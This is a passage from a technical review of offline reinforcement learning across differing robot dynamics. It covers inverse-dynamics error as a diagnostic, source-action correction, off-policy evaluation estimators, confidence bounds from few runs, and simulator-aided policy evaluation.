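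Every log contains $s$, $a$ and $s'$, so an engineer can fit an inverse-dynamics model to the target log and score it without running the target robot. The model's held-out error, measured on target runs left out of training, indicates whether the log is large enough to learn how the robot responds to its motors. Its source error, measured on source transitions, can indicate that the dynamics differ. For example, if the source robot needed more torque for the same movement, the model will predict too little torque.

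The source error is meaningful only when compared with the held-out error. A model that is off by 0.3 on the robot it was trained on will be off by at least that much, on average, on an identical robot.

### A point mass under two gravities

Take a small mass that moves only up and down. Its velocity is $v$, its action $a$ is an upward acceleration, and each step lasts $dt$ seconds:

$$v' = v + (a - g)\,dt, \qquad\text{so}\qquad a = \frac{v' - v}{dt} + g.$$

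The equation on the right is the inverse model. Let gravity be 9.81 m/s² in the source and 4.905 in the target, and suppose the target model is perfect. In a source transition, $(v'-v)/dt$ equals $a - 9.81$, so the target model predicts

$$\hat{a} = (a - 9.81) + 4.905 = a - 4.905.$$

Every prediction is 4.905 too low, regardless of speed, action or time step. For example, when the source mass hovers, the logged action is 9.81, but the model predicts 4.905, the action needed to hover in the target.

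A perfect forward model of the target would be wrong by $4.905\,dt$ on the same transitions, or 0.049 m/s with a step of 0.01 seconds. The inverse model divides by $dt$, which makes the gap a hundred times larger numerically but amplifies sensor noise by the same factor. If each velocity reading has a random error of 0.01 m/s, the predicted action has a random error of about 1.4 m/s². A single row is therefore unreliable, but averaging over many rows reveals the constant shift.

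A change in mass instead produces an error that grows with the force applied. Let the action be a force $F$, with a mass of 1 kg in the source, 1.2 kg in the target and the same gravity in both. The motor contributes an acceleration of $F/m$, so the target model predicts $1.2F$ for a source transition. The error is $0.2F$, which is 2 newtons for a 10-newton push but only 0.02 newtons for a 0.1-newton push. If the log mostly contains transitions where the mass is falling with its motor nearly off, a 20% change in mass is almost undetectable.

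An engineer can tell these two cases apart by plotting the signed error against the recorded action. The change in gravity shifts the whole line down, and the change in mass tilts it. If both change, the error is $0.2F - 5.886$, which is zero at a push of 29.4 newtons. If the source operator usually pushed about that hard, the log would show almost no error even though the two systems differ in both mass and gravity.

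In free flight, the inverse model cannot detect a change in gravity. Suppose the mass is a pogo stick that can push only against the ground. In the air, $v' = v - g\,dt$ whatever the motor does, so the two velocities contain no information about the action. At best, the model predicts the operator's average action at that speed. Its error is then the spread of the operator's actions around that average, which does not depend on gravity. A forward model, by contrast, would be wrong by 0.049 m/s at every step of the flight.

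Walking robots can still move their limbs in the air, so an inverse model can recover the torques from the joint angles. But gravity accelerates every part of a falling body equally, so it doesn't change how the limbs move relative to one another. The model can therefore predict the torques correctly without revealing that gravity has halved. Halving gravity also doubles the time in the air for a given take-off speed, so the target log contains a larger share of steps where the change can go undetected.

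### A low error without any physics

The prediction with the lowest squared error is the average logged action for a given pair of states. By Bayes' rule, that average depends on the operator as well as the system:

$$P(a \mid s, s') \;\propto\; P(s' \mid s, a)\;\pi_b(a \mid s).$$

The operator's habits affect the model's prediction only when several actions lead from $s$ to $s'$, biasing it towards whichever of those actions the operator preferred.

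An operator who always takes the same action in the same state creates a worse problem, because a network can then predict the action from $s$ and ignore $s'$. Suppose two identical point masses move under gravity of 4.905 m/s². The target operator steadies the mass with $a = 4.905 - v$, and the source operator brakes three times as hard, with $a = 4.905 - 3v$. A network that has learned the target operator's rule has zero held-out error. At a speed of 1 m/s in the source log, it predicts 3.905 but the logged action is 1.905, an error of 2 even though the dynamics are identical. A network that had learned the physics would have zero error on both the held-out data and the source log, so zero held-out error does not show that a network has learned the physics.

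The engineer can check whether a low inverse-dynamics error reflects the dynamics by training another network to predict actions from the current state alone. If this network predicts held-out actions almost as well as the inverse model does, the low error mostly shows that the operator was predictable. This is most likely when the target logs come from an expert with a repetitive gait.

A longer history makes the shortcut easier, because a repeated gait lets the model predict each action from the previous ones. Some systems still need the history. Christiano, Shah and colleagues (2016), in *Transfer from Simulation to Real World through Learning Deep Inverse Dynamics Model*, gave their network several past observations and actions so that it could infer hidden conditions such as motor temperature or slack in the gears. History brought only a minor improvement in their simulated tests, which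 did not include such conditions by design.

### Errors that do no harm

Some action errors have no effect on the robot's movement. Suppose two motors turn the same joint, and the operator sometimes used one at full power and sometimes the other. The log contains the actions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the model predicts (0.5, 0.5). The predicted total torque is correct, but the squared error is 0.5 on every record, and more data will not reduce it. Opposed cables or tendons cause the same problem, because tightening both together changes the action without moving the joint.

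A similar problem arises when a joint is pressed against its stop. Kim and colleagues' kinematic shift leaves HalfCheetah's back thigh less than one degree of movement, so the torque on that joint barely affects the next state. The inverse model can't reliably infer the torque from the transition, and its error may be large even though applying the wrong torque there wouldn't hurt the policy's performance.

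Saturation can make identical robots appear to have different dynamics when their logs record different quantities. If a motor cannot exceed a torque of 1, commands of 1 and 1.5 have the same result. If the source log records the commanded torque and the target log records the applied torque, the logged actions will differ whenever a command exceeds the limit.

Contact with the ground can make the error large and important. Pressing a planted foot harder against a rigid floor may change the posture by less than the sensors can measure, but the extra force may determine whether the foot slips. The model has to infer a large difference in torque from a tiny difference in position. A foot that lands partway through a step makes this harder, since two actions can have different effects before and after it touches down.

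What matters for training is the effect of a wrong label on value. If a record says that $\hat{a}$ led to $s'$ when the target would have needed $a$, the resulting value discrepancy is approximately

$$\nabla V(s')^{\top}\, \frac{\partial s'}{\partial a}\,(a - \hat{a}).$$

The first factor is how quickly value changes with posture, which is greatest near a fall. The middle factor is how strongly the action moves the robot, which is close to zero for a joint against its stop. An engineer can estimate the middle factor with a forward model, but the first needs a target value function, which is hard to learn reliably from the two logs.

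As with distances between transitions, the error depends on units, so a joint whose torque runs to 100 will swamp one whose torque runs to 1. Dividing each joint's mean squared error by the variance of its logged action puts the joints on a common scale, where 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 is no better than always predicting the average. The raw errors should be kept too, because a joint that hardly moved in the log has a tiny variance and can show a large ratio for a trivial error.

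### Nine times less error, five more points

Kim and colleagues measured how TCE's inverse model improves with more target data:

| Target transitions | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action error | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.042 | 0.015 |
| Normalised score | 90.3 | 94.0 | 94.4 | 95.0 |

The score at 5,000 transitions matches their result for the Ant with altered front legs, medium source data and expert target data, so they probably used that task here. Going from 2,000 to 20,000 transitions cuts the error by 89% and raises the score by 4.7 points. Most of the increase in score comes with the first 3,000 extra transitions. The last 15,000 cut the error by more than three quarters but add only one point, which is small compared with the standard deviation of 3 to 4.5 points between training runs. Requiring an error below 0.02 would therefore have meant collecting 20,000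 transitions instead of 5,000, with no detectable benefit.

Even the 4.7 points may have little to do with the inverse model, because a larger target log also improves the network that generates next states and gives IQL more real transitions to train on.

The error is hard to interpret because it may be an average over joints. If 0.065 is a mean squared error over Ant's eight joints, it could be an error of about 0.25 on every joint, or 0.72 on one joint and none on the others. In the second case, that joint might be the one that keeps the robot upright.

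In the coverage experiment from the previous section, where TCE borrowed a growing share of source states, they also measured the errors in the generated data. The averages cover the 36 morphology pairs:

| Share of source states | Action error | Reward error | Next-state error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.038 | 0.024 | 0.016 | 54.6 |
| 10% | 0.062 | 0.025 | 0.024 | 55.8 |
| 20% | 0.066 | 0.025 | 0.029 | 57.4 |
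| 50% | 0.085 | 0.052 | 0.046 | 52.1 |
| 90% | 0.118 | 0.069 | 0.052 | 50.9 |

Action error is lowest when no source states are borrowed, but that setting has only the third-best score of the five. The score falls once borrowing exceeds 20%, though action error may not be the main reason. Between 20% and 50%, action error rises by 29%, while reward error doubles and next-state error grows by more than half.

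Large errors do matter. The TCE variant that generates action, reward and next state together had an action error of 0.180 and scored only 46.5. But its next-state error was also more than five times that of the standard method with the same share of source states.

The two experiments also show that inverse-dynamics error does not rank policies by itself, even when it is measured well. An action error of 0.065 goes with a score of 94.0 in one experiment, while an error of 0.066 goes with a score of 57.4 in the other, because the tasks differ.

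An engineer could not have measured the errors in the coverage experiment before deployment, because a generated transition has no recorded action to compare with. Kim and colleagues used a reference inverse model of the target to find the correct action, and the target simulator to check rewards and next states. An engineer with only logs can calculate the error on held-out target runs, but those runs stay close to the postures the model trained on, while the generated states spread away from them.

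The action error also varies by robot, which the averages don't show. On Hopper, it climbs sharply at the higher shares of source states, so a share that is safe for another robot may be too high for Hopper. The measurements cover only morphology shift, so they leave out HalfCheetah at half gravity, where TCE(Gen) did far worse than pooled training and a warning would have been most useful.

### Using the model to correct actions

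Inverse models were first used in transfer to control robots. Christiano and colleagues wanted to take a policy that worked in a simulator and run it on a physical robot. At each step, their program computed the policy's action, used the simulator to predict where that action would lead, and then used an inverse model of the real robot to choose the action that would lead there in reality. The robot executed this action instead of the policy's, so the simulated and real robots could have differently calibrated motors, or even different numbers of actuators, provided they moved the same joints.

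The approach assumes that the simulator's sequence of postures still works on the real robot and that only the torques are wrong. This is reasonable if the two differ in friction or motor strength, but much less reasonable for a robot without a thigh, which may need a different gait.

Christiano and colleagues could also collect new data, which offline learning does not allow. They ran the robot with an early version of the inverse model, added occasional random actions, and retrained the model on the results. This data worked significantly better than data from random controls because it came from movements the robot would later have to make. An engineer with a fixed target log has only the movements the previous operator chose.

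Grounded action transformation, a related method from the same period, instead corrects actions inside the simulator so that the simulated robot moves like the real one and a policy can train there.

*Cross-Domain Offline Policy Adaptation via Selective Transition Correction* (Yan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to fixed logs. Its method, STC, keeps both states of a source transition and replaces the action with $\hat{a} = f(s,s')$, the action that an inverse model trained on target data predicts. At half gravity, STC would change the hovering point mass's action from 9.81 to 4.905, making the source record correct for the target.

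Changing the action can also change the reward, for instance if the robot pays a penalty for large torques. STC fits a reward model $\hat{r}(s,a)$ to the target log and adjusts the recorded reward along its slope:

$$r_{new} = r + \alpha\, \nabla_a \hat{r}(s,a)^{\top}(\hat{a} - a), \qquad \alpha = 0.5.$$

Yan and colleagues avoid predicting the new reward outright because they have no way to check such a prediction. They can check the action with a forward model $F$, also trained on the target log, which predicts the change in state. STC accepts the new action only if

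$$\|F(s,\hat{a}) - (s'-s)\|^2 < \lambda\, \|F(s,a) - (s'-s)\|^2.$$

Otherwise it keeps the original action and reward. Yan and colleagues added this test because correcting every transition helped in some environments but badly hurt performance in others. They attributed this to the inverse model being trained on only 5,000 transitions.

The test cannot correct a transition that the target robot could never make, such as the source robot's jump across the ditch. The inverse model outputs a torque anyway, and whether the test accepts or rejects that torque, the recorded next state is still a safe landing. The Bellman backup therefore still uses the wrong next state.

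Both models also learn from the same few target runs, so they can be wrong together, and the test is not a fully independent check. Its strictness depends on $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 1$, the new action must fit the forward model better than the old one, but with $\lambda = 5$, it passes even if its error is almost five times as large as the old action's. Yan and colleagues tried both values and reported the better result for each environment, but choosing $\lambda$ this way requires running the policy in the target.

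On 24 tasks with halved gravity or altered bodies, STC averages 43.6 and pooled IQL averages 28.2. STC scores highest of seven methods on 18 of these tasks. On HalfCheetah with an altered body, it scores below pooled IQL with two of the three source logs (19.5 against 24.5, and 16.8 against 21.1). With friction halved, the averages over 12 tasks are much closer, at 56.3 for STC and 53.1 for pooled IQL. STC also trains its policy with a different objective from IQL's, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the new actions. STC performed poorly in a test with correction switched off, which is more direct evidence of that effect.

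More target data should make the inverse model more accurate, but it can also make correction unnecessary. On Walker2d with altered legs, STC scores 56.7 and pooled IQL 31.5 when both have 5,000 target transitions. With 100,000, STC scores 67.4 and pooled IQL 75.6.

Two other pieces of evidence for STC are weaker than they appear. Yan and colleagues plot the actions and show that correction brings their distribution closer to that of the target log, but a network trained to reproduce target actions would tend to do this even if it had learned only the operator's habits. They also prove that the corrected data differ from the target's dynamics by at most $\kappa + \epsilon$, where $\kappa$ reflects the inverse model's error and $\epsilon$ is the largest gap between the two systems before correction. Even if a perfect inverse model reduced $\kappa$ to zero, the bound would still be $\epsilon$,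 so the theorem does not show that correction narrows the gap.

### A threshold from the target's own runs

No single threshold separates good action errors from bad ones in every case, because the error depends on the robot, the operator and the units. The threshold has to come from target data alone, like the baseline in the previous section. The procedure below assumes five target runs.

1. Train the inverse model on four runs and calculate its error on the fifth, separately for each joint. Repeat until each run has been left out once, with the same network, scaling and training time.
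2. Do the same with a network that sees only the current state. Where the next state barely improves the prediction, the inverse error cannot be used to judge the dynamics of that joint.
3. Repeat step 1 with two and three training runs. If the error still falls steeply between three and four, the target log is too small for the model, and a high source error may only reflect poor training.
4. Take the largest of the five held-out errors from step 1 as the threshold. Score every source run with the same models and count the share above it.
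5. Plot the signed source errors against the recorded actions, with separate plots for flight and ground contact, and put the forward model's errors beside them.

Step 4 gives the share of source runs whose error exceeds the largest of the five target errors. If source and target runs came from the same system and the same kind of operator, this share would exceed $p$ with probability $(1-p)^5$, which is 5% for $p = 0.45$. Suppose the held-out target errors are 0.05, 0.06, 0.06, 0.07 and 0.09, and 700 of 1,000 source runs have an error above 0.09. A share that large would occur by chance about once in 400 times. The calculation treats the five errors as independent, which is only roughly true.

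A single source run is much weaker evidence. Its error would exceed the largest of five target errors one time in six even if the systems did not differ, and the engineer would need 19 target runs to reduce that to one in twenty. Checking many joints also produces false alarms. With Ant's eight joints, the required share has to rise from 45% to about 64% to keep the overall risk near 5%.

A result above the threshold can have several causes. The two-controller comparison from the previous section can reveal an operator effect, and repeating step 4 on source states close to the target data can reveal extrapolation. If the error persists, its pattern may help identify the physical change. A constant offset suggests a steady force such as gravity, and an error that grows with the action suggests a change in mass or motor strength.

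An inverse-dynamics error below the threshold suggests that the dynamics match only where the action visibly affects the next state. During flight, or when a joint is against its stop, the engineer has to rely on the forward model instead. If the forward model's error is high in flight while the inverse error is normal, a change in gravity is a likely explanation. Relabelling the source actions would not correct this, because no action in the air could have produced the target's next state.

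## Can a policy's return in the target be estimated without running it?

An engineer who has measured the dynamics gap and the inverse-dynamics error still does not know how much reward a policy will earn in the target. Off-policy evaluation estimates the return of one policy, the candidate, from data that another policy collected. The main estimators reweight logged runs, fit a Q-function for the candidate, roll the candidate out in a learned model, or combine reweighting with a Q-function. All assume that the logs come from the system on which the candidate will run, so in a transfer problem only the scarce target log qualifies.

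### Reweighting logged runs

Importance sampling gives more weight to the logged runs that the candidate would have been more likely to produce. The weight of a run $\tau$ is its probability under the candidate $\pi$ divided by its probability under the behaviour policy $\pi_b$. Both probabilities contain the same factors for the starting state and the dynamics. These cancel, which leaves

$$w(\tau) = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}, \qquad \hat{J}_{IS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(\tau_i)\,G(\tau_i),$$

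where $G(\tau)$ is the discounted sum of rewards in the run. If the old operator jumped the ditch half the time and the candidate always jumps, runs with a jump count double and the others count zero. The method needs no model of the robot, and over many possible logs its average is exactly right.

Its weakness is the product. The weights average 1, but their spread grows with every step. Suppose the per-step ratio has a second moment (the average of its square) of 1.1 in every state, where 1 would mean identical policies. Over 200 steps the second moment of the weight is

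$$1.1^{200} \approx 1.9 \times 10^{8}.$$

Even if every run earned the same return, the engineer would need about 190 million runs to bring the standard error down to the size of the return, and the usual target log holds five. Over 1,000 steps, the engineer would need about $2.5 \times 10^{41}$ runs.

A second moment of 1.1 corresponds to a small difference between policies. If both choose torques from normal distributions with the same spread, the difference is equivalent to shifting one torque by 0.31 standard deviations, or each of Ant's eight torques by 0.11. The median weight after 200 steps is then about 0.00007, and only 1.5% of runs have a weight above 1. Five logged runs will usually all have tiny weights, so the estimated return will be close to zero even for an excellent policy. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$ restores the scale, but the estimate is then roughly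 the return of the run with the largest weight, which the old controller produced.

The problem is worse for deterministic candidates. A policy that outputs one exact torque per state will almost never match a logged torque, so every run gets a weight of zero. Adding noise to the candidate avoids the zero weights, but the estimate is then for a different policy.

Some later methods replace the product with a ratio of visiting frequencies. *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling* (2019) compares how often the two policies reach each state at each step. A related version, which *SimuDICE* (2024) uses, pools all the steps. Rescaled to a discounted sum, it is

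$$\hat{J} = \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\,m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\zeta_i\,r_i,$$

where $m$ is the number of logged transitions and $\zeta_i$ is the discounted share of its time that the candidate spends at the $i$-th logged state and action, divided by the log's share. This removes the exponential growth, but nobody knows the candidate's share. The method has to learn the ratio from logged next states, and no finite ratio exists where the candidate leaves the log's coverage.

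### Fitting a Q-function or a model

Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) applies the Bellman backup to a fixed candidate, as a series of regressions:

$$Q_{k+1} = \arg\min_Q \sum_{(s,a,r,s')\in\mathcal{D}} \Big(Q(s,a) - r - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s')}[Q_k(s',a')]\Big)^2.$$

After many rounds, the estimate is the average Q-value of the candidate's first actions over the starting states. FQE does not multiply ratios together, so long episodes do not make the estimate explode. But the regression needs values for the candidate's actions $a'$, and where the log lacks those actions, the network extrapolates, as it does in training. FQE never shifts the policy towards high values, but the candidate may already favour actions that another network overvalued for lack of data, and the evaluating network has the same gaps in its data.

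A learned model offers a third route. The engineer fits next-state and reward models to the log, runs the candidate in them $N$ times and averages the results:

$$\hat{J}_{model} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t}\gamma^t\,\hat{r}(\hat{s}_t^{\,i},a_t^i), \qquad a_t^i \sim \pi(\cdot\mid\hat{s}_t^{\,i}), \quad \hat{s}_{t+1}^{\,i} \sim \hat{P}(\cdot\mid\hat{s}_t^{\,i},a_t^i).$$

In a learned model, each prediction becomes the input to the next, so a small error in posture can carry the simulated robot to states where the model is less accurate. Averaging more rollouts reduces the noise in the estimated return but not this error. In *PERRY*, Mandyam, Meng and colleagues (2025) used a model learned from logs to estimate the return of a HalfCheetah policy. The estimate was 1,424, 28% below the true return of 1,976.

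Recent models can do much better at ranking. In *DriftWorld* (2026), a learned model's average scores had a correlation of 0.98 with the reference simulator's across seven policies for pushing a T-shaped block, against 0.86 for an earlier model. Across nine policies for other manipulation tasks, the correlations were 0.996 and 0.962, respectively. Both comparisons used a simulator as the reference, not hardware. A high correlation also doesn't rule out a constant error, since a model that scores every policy exactly 20 points too high still has a correlation of 1.

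### Combining the two

Doubly robust estimators start from a fitted Q-function and correct it with reweighted data. For one logged run, the estimate is

$$\hat{V}(s_0) + \sum_t \gamma^t\, w_{0:t}\,\big[r_t + \gamma\hat{V}(s_{t+1}) - \hat{Q}(s_t,a_t)\big],$$

where $w_{0:t}$ is the product of the ratios up to step $t$. If $\hat{Q}$ is right, the bracket averages zero and errors in the weights do no harm. If the weights are right, the bracket repairs the errors in $\hat{Q}$ on average. The estimator therefore needs only one of its two parts to be correct.

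When the estimated Q-function $\hat{Q}$ is inaccurate and runs are long, a doubly robust estimator multiplies large error terms by its importance weights, which can make its confidence interval very wide. Mandyam and colleagues' doubly robust 95% interval for HalfCheetah was $5.5\times10^{31}$ wide, for a return of about 2,000. They attribute this to the learning algorithm, which failed to find an accurate Q-function.

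### Pooled logs approve the policy they produced

In the ditch example, adding the source log to make up for having only five target runs makes every estimator repeat the training error. Jumping is worth 10 in the source and 0 in the target, and 990 of the 1,000 recorded jumps come from the source. Importance sampling averages the logged jumps and gets 9.9. FQE fits the same value, and so does a learned model, which predicts a safe landing 99% of the time. The doubly robust correction is 0.1 on each source jump and −9.9 on each target jump, so it sums to zero over the merged log and leaves the estimate at 9.9. The agreement among the four estimates would look like strong confirmation, but relying on them would mean choosing to jump, which is worth 0 in the target, over walking round, which is worth 6.

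Retraining the evaluator with another random seed or on a held-out tenth of the merged log would not help, because the held-out transitions also come mostly from the source environment.

A sounder way to use the doubly robust formula is to fit $\hat{Q}$ on all the records and compute the correction from the target records alone. At the ditch, the correction is then −9.9 and the estimate is 0, which is right. However, this correction depends on the ten target jumps, and a log of five runs may contain no jumps.

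A low Bellman error is no safeguard either. This error is the difference between a Q-function's value and the value that the backup would assign, and engineers can compute something close to it from logs. Write $e(s,a)$ for the error that matters, the difference between $Q(s,a)$ and the candidate's true Q-value. Then

$$\text{Bellman error}(s,a) = e(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[e(s',a')\big].$$

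*Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (2022) proves that a smaller Bellman error across all states and actions does not guarantee a smaller value error at any of them. For example, at $\gamma = 0.99$, a Q-function that is 100 too high everywhere has a Bellman error of $100 - 99 = 1$. One that is alternately 10 too high and 10 too low along each run has a Bellman error of magnitude 19.9, so the first has ten times the value error but about a twentieth of the Bellman error.

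That result holds even when the engineer knows the true dynamics. On pooled data, the error is also measured against the wrong system. Over the 1,000 logged jumps, the mean squared error is 0.99 for the false value of 9.9 and 99 for the correct target value of 0, so picking the Q-function with the lower error would pick the wrong one.

### Lower bounds from five runs

Before a risky deployment, an engineer may care less about the best estimate than about a floor: a number that the true return exceeds with, say, 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality gives one for $n$ independent values between 0 and $b$:

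$$J \ge \bar{G} - b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\bar{G}$ is their average and $\delta$ is the accepted risk of error. With $n = 5$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the deduction is 55% of the range. On a scale from 0 to 100, five perfect runs of the candidate itself would guarantee a return of only 45. Shrinking the deduction to 5 points takes 599 runs.

Logged runs from another policy give a looser bound, because the range $b$ must include the largest possible weight. Even if no per-step ratio exceeds 1.5, a 200-step weight can reach $1.7\times10^{35}$, which makes the bound useless. Clipping the weights reduces $b$. If returns are never negative, the lower bound stays valid, because clipping can only lower the average. Mandyam and colleagues clip at a level that grows with $\sqrt{n}$. For five runs, clipping the weights at $\sqrt{5}$ gives a deduction of 1.22 when the best possible return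 is 1.

Intervals based on the normal distribution look narrower, but they can be badly wrong when there are few runs. In the example with slightly shifted torques, a 95% interval from five runs of 200 steps would lie entirely below the true return more than nine times in ten, even if all the runs earned the same return. This is because the rare runs with huge weights are missing from the sample, so its spread does not reflect them.

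These bounds also rest on assumptions that logs may not satisfy:

- The runs are independent. Five runs on one battery charge may not be.
- The behaviour policy had some chance of taking every action that the candidate takes, and its probabilities are known. Many hand-written controllers are deterministic.
- Returns and weights have known limits.
- The logged system has the target's dynamics. A flawless 95% bound from source logs is a bound on the return in the source.

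Mandyam and colleagues construct a narrower interval for the value of a single starting state. They generate model runs to accompany the logged ones and set the interval's width from the differences in return, pooling runs with similar starting states and similar differences. On HalfCheetah the interval was 40 wide and contained the true value, although over 25 repetitions nominal 95% intervals contained it 92% of the time. Their theorem includes an allowance for lost coverage that grows quickly with the number of state variables. For HalfCheetah, which has 17, halving the radius within which starting states count as similar multiplies one term in the allowance by about 47 million.

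### Choosing among candidates

An engineer with ten candidate policies may only need to know which is best, a problem called offline policy selection. Selection is easier than evaluation when all the policies share the same errors, since an estimator that overstates every return by 30 points still picks the best one. In transfer, the errors are seldom shared. Estimates from pooled data overstate returns most for policies that depend on source dynamics, so they rank jumping above walking round.

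In the worst case, policy selection is as hard as policy evaluation. If the task had an extra first move that ended the episode at once with a known reward $x$, a selector that reliably chose between taking $x$ and running the candidate would reveal whether the candidate's return was above or below $x$. Ten such choices, each halving the range, would determine a return between 0 and 100 to within 0.1. So no method can select reliably on every problem with much less data than evaluation needs. *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) examines the conditions under which selection is easier.

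The highest of several estimates also tends to be too high. If ten candidate policies are equally good and their estimates are independent, each with a standard error of 10 points, the highest estimate will be about 15 points too high on average. The usual remedy is to re-estimate the chosen policy's return from runs not used to choose it, but a log of five runs leaves very few for this.

### What the benchmarks measured

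The main benchmark for these estimators is DOPE, introduced in *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021). One part uses D4RL and the other uses RL Unplugged, another collection of offline datasets. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the policies to be evaluated as snapshots saved at exponentially increasing intervals during training, so they range from poor to skilled. DOPE scores an estimator on its absolute error, on the rank correlation between estimated and true returns, and on regret@k, the return lost by taking the best of the estimator's top $k$ policies instead of the best policy overall. *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2021) introduced a second benchmark, designed to stress-test estimators under varied conditions.

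DOPE estimated the behaviour policy's action probabilities from the logs, as an engineer without records of them would have to. *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) used the true probabilities and reports more accurate estimates from both per-step importance sampling and the doubly robust method. DOPE's scores for those two methods therefore include the error from estimating the behaviour policy.

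Later work, such as *STITCH-OPE* (2025), keeps this format. *STITCH-OPE* evaluates policies by joining short generated pieces of trajectory. It uses ten candidate policies per task and five random seeds, and obtains the true returns by running each candidate in the environment. In all these comparisons, the logs and the true returns come from the same system, so a high rank is no evidence that an estimator works under a dynamics gap. A D4RL dataset can also be hundreds of times larger than a 5,000-transition target log.

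### Estimators for changed dynamics

If the engineer can still run the source system, or a simulator of it, the candidate can run there, and the weights then have to correct for the physics instead of the policy:

$$w(\tau) = \prod_t \frac{P_{tar}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}{P_{src}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}.$$

*Off Environment Evaluation Using Convex Risk Minimization* (2021) estimates this transition ratio from a small target dataset and uses it to predict performance in the target. The method was tested on standard simulators and a real robot. The quality of the target data affected the result, and data from a suboptimal policy tended to generalise well, perhaps because it covers more varied states. The bus study's classifiers failed to learn this same ratio, which breaks down when the dynamics are deterministic.

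Hemo, Sefi and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates*, avoid that ratio and let the simulator reduce noise without supplying any of the values to be learned. For each target transition they reset the simulator to the logged state, apply the logged action and record where it leads. Let $\delta_{tar}$ be the Bellman residual with the logged next state and $\delta_{sim}$ the residual with the simulated one. The loss is

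$$\mathbb{E}_{tar}\big[\delta_{tar}^2 - \lambda\,\delta_{sim}^2\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{sim}\big[w(s,a)\,\delta_{sim}^2\big],$$

where $w(s,a)$ is the ratio of how often each state-action pair occurs in the two systems. On average the two simulated terms cancel, so the update points where target data alone would send it, however wrong the simulator's physics. If $\lambda$ has its best value, the variance is never higher than with target data alone.

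The method needs a simulator that can start from any state, and a fixed source log cannot replace that simulator. The theory also assumes that the candidate policy itself collected the target data and that the engineer knows $w$. Simulated next states remove only the noise that comes from which states and actions the target log happens to contain, and they cannot reduce the randomness of the real next states.

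### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

The same idea works on whole runs. Let $f$ be the candidate's score in simulation and $Y$ its score on the real system from the same starting conditions. With $n$ paired runs and $N$ further simulated ones, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat{J} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,(Y_i - f_i).$$

If 1,000 simulated runs average 80, and ten paired runs average 78 in simulation and 60 in reality, the estimate is $80 - (78 - 60) = 62$. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. The estimate is unbiased no matter how poor the simulator is, provided the conditions for the paired runs and the 1,000 simulated runs come from the same distribution.

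Whether it narrows the interval depends on how well the simulator predicts which runs go well. Multiply every $f$ by a coefficient $\lambda$, and let $\sigma_Y$ and $\sigma_f$ be the standard deviations of the real and simulated scores and $c$ their correlation. For large $N$, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\sigma_Y^2 - 2\lambda c\,\sigma_Y\sigma_f + \lambda^2\sigma_f^2}{n},$$

which is lowest at $\lambda = c\,\sigma_Y/\sigma_f$, where it equals $(1-c^2)\,\sigma_Y^2/n$. Real runs alone give $\sigma_Y^2/n$. With the plain formula ($\lambda = 1$) and equal spreads, the correction helps only if $c$ exceeds 0.5, and at $c = 0$ it doubles the variance.

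Badithela, Snyder and colleagues tried this in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025), using a robot arm that picks up and places toy kitchen items. They built a simulated copy of each of about 120 objects and used 60 paired evaluations at a time. In *X4Val* (2026), Luo, Watson and colleagues do without paired evaluations. They train a network on data from other regions, simulators or earlier policy versions to predict a run's score from its starting conditions, and use the prediction as $f$. The last column below gives the reduction in variance for their two driving studies. This equals the share of evaluations that can be skipped with no loss of precision.

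| Test | Real or target evaluations | Correlation | Evaluations saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badithela: policy trained on one task | 60 | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| Badithela: general policy, four starting positions | 60 | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| Badithela: same policy, three starting positions | 60 | −0.05 | None |
| Luo: new version of a driving policy | 200 | About 0.83 | 38.4% |
| Luo: driving policy moved from the US to Germany | Varied | Not given | 15–20% |

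At a correlation of 0.72, the best coefficient $\lambda$ would make the interval 31% narrower. Badithela and colleagues' interval shrank by 14%, from 0.187 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. They kept $\lambda$ at 1 and used a method whose guarantee holds for any number of runs, which widens the interval. Estimating $\lambda$ from the same few pairs gives tighter intervals, but in their tests those intervals contained the true value less often than the stated confidence level, and coverage could worsen as they added simulations. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) also builds its interval for small samples, and assigns about 90% of the permitted error to the correction term, which is estimated from the few real runs.

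The second and third rows differ only in whether the tests included a fourth starting position, which was hard both in simulation and in reality. When it was included, the simulator could predict much of the variation in scores. The remaining differences were too subtle for the simulator to predict, so the benefit vanished when that position was left out. The correlation therefore depends on the test conditions as well as the simulator. It also measures something different from the correlations reported for *DriftWorld*, which compare policies with one another. A simulator can rank policies well and still be useless for narrowing the interval around one of them. Walking robots may be a difficult case, because benchmark runs start from almost the same posture and give a simulator little variation to predict.

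The guarantee also requires the extra simulated conditions to match the real ones. Badithela and colleagues only approximated this match, by taking extra objects from a public library and removing those unlike the real set. Luo and colleagues can train their predictor on any data, but every sample in the final estimate must come from the deployment distribution. In their driving studies, the outcomes came from logged clips or a simulator. They also tested a real block-stacking arm, using 100 real runs, 5,000 simulated runs and 200 photographs of starting positions, and the variance fell in every configuration they tried.

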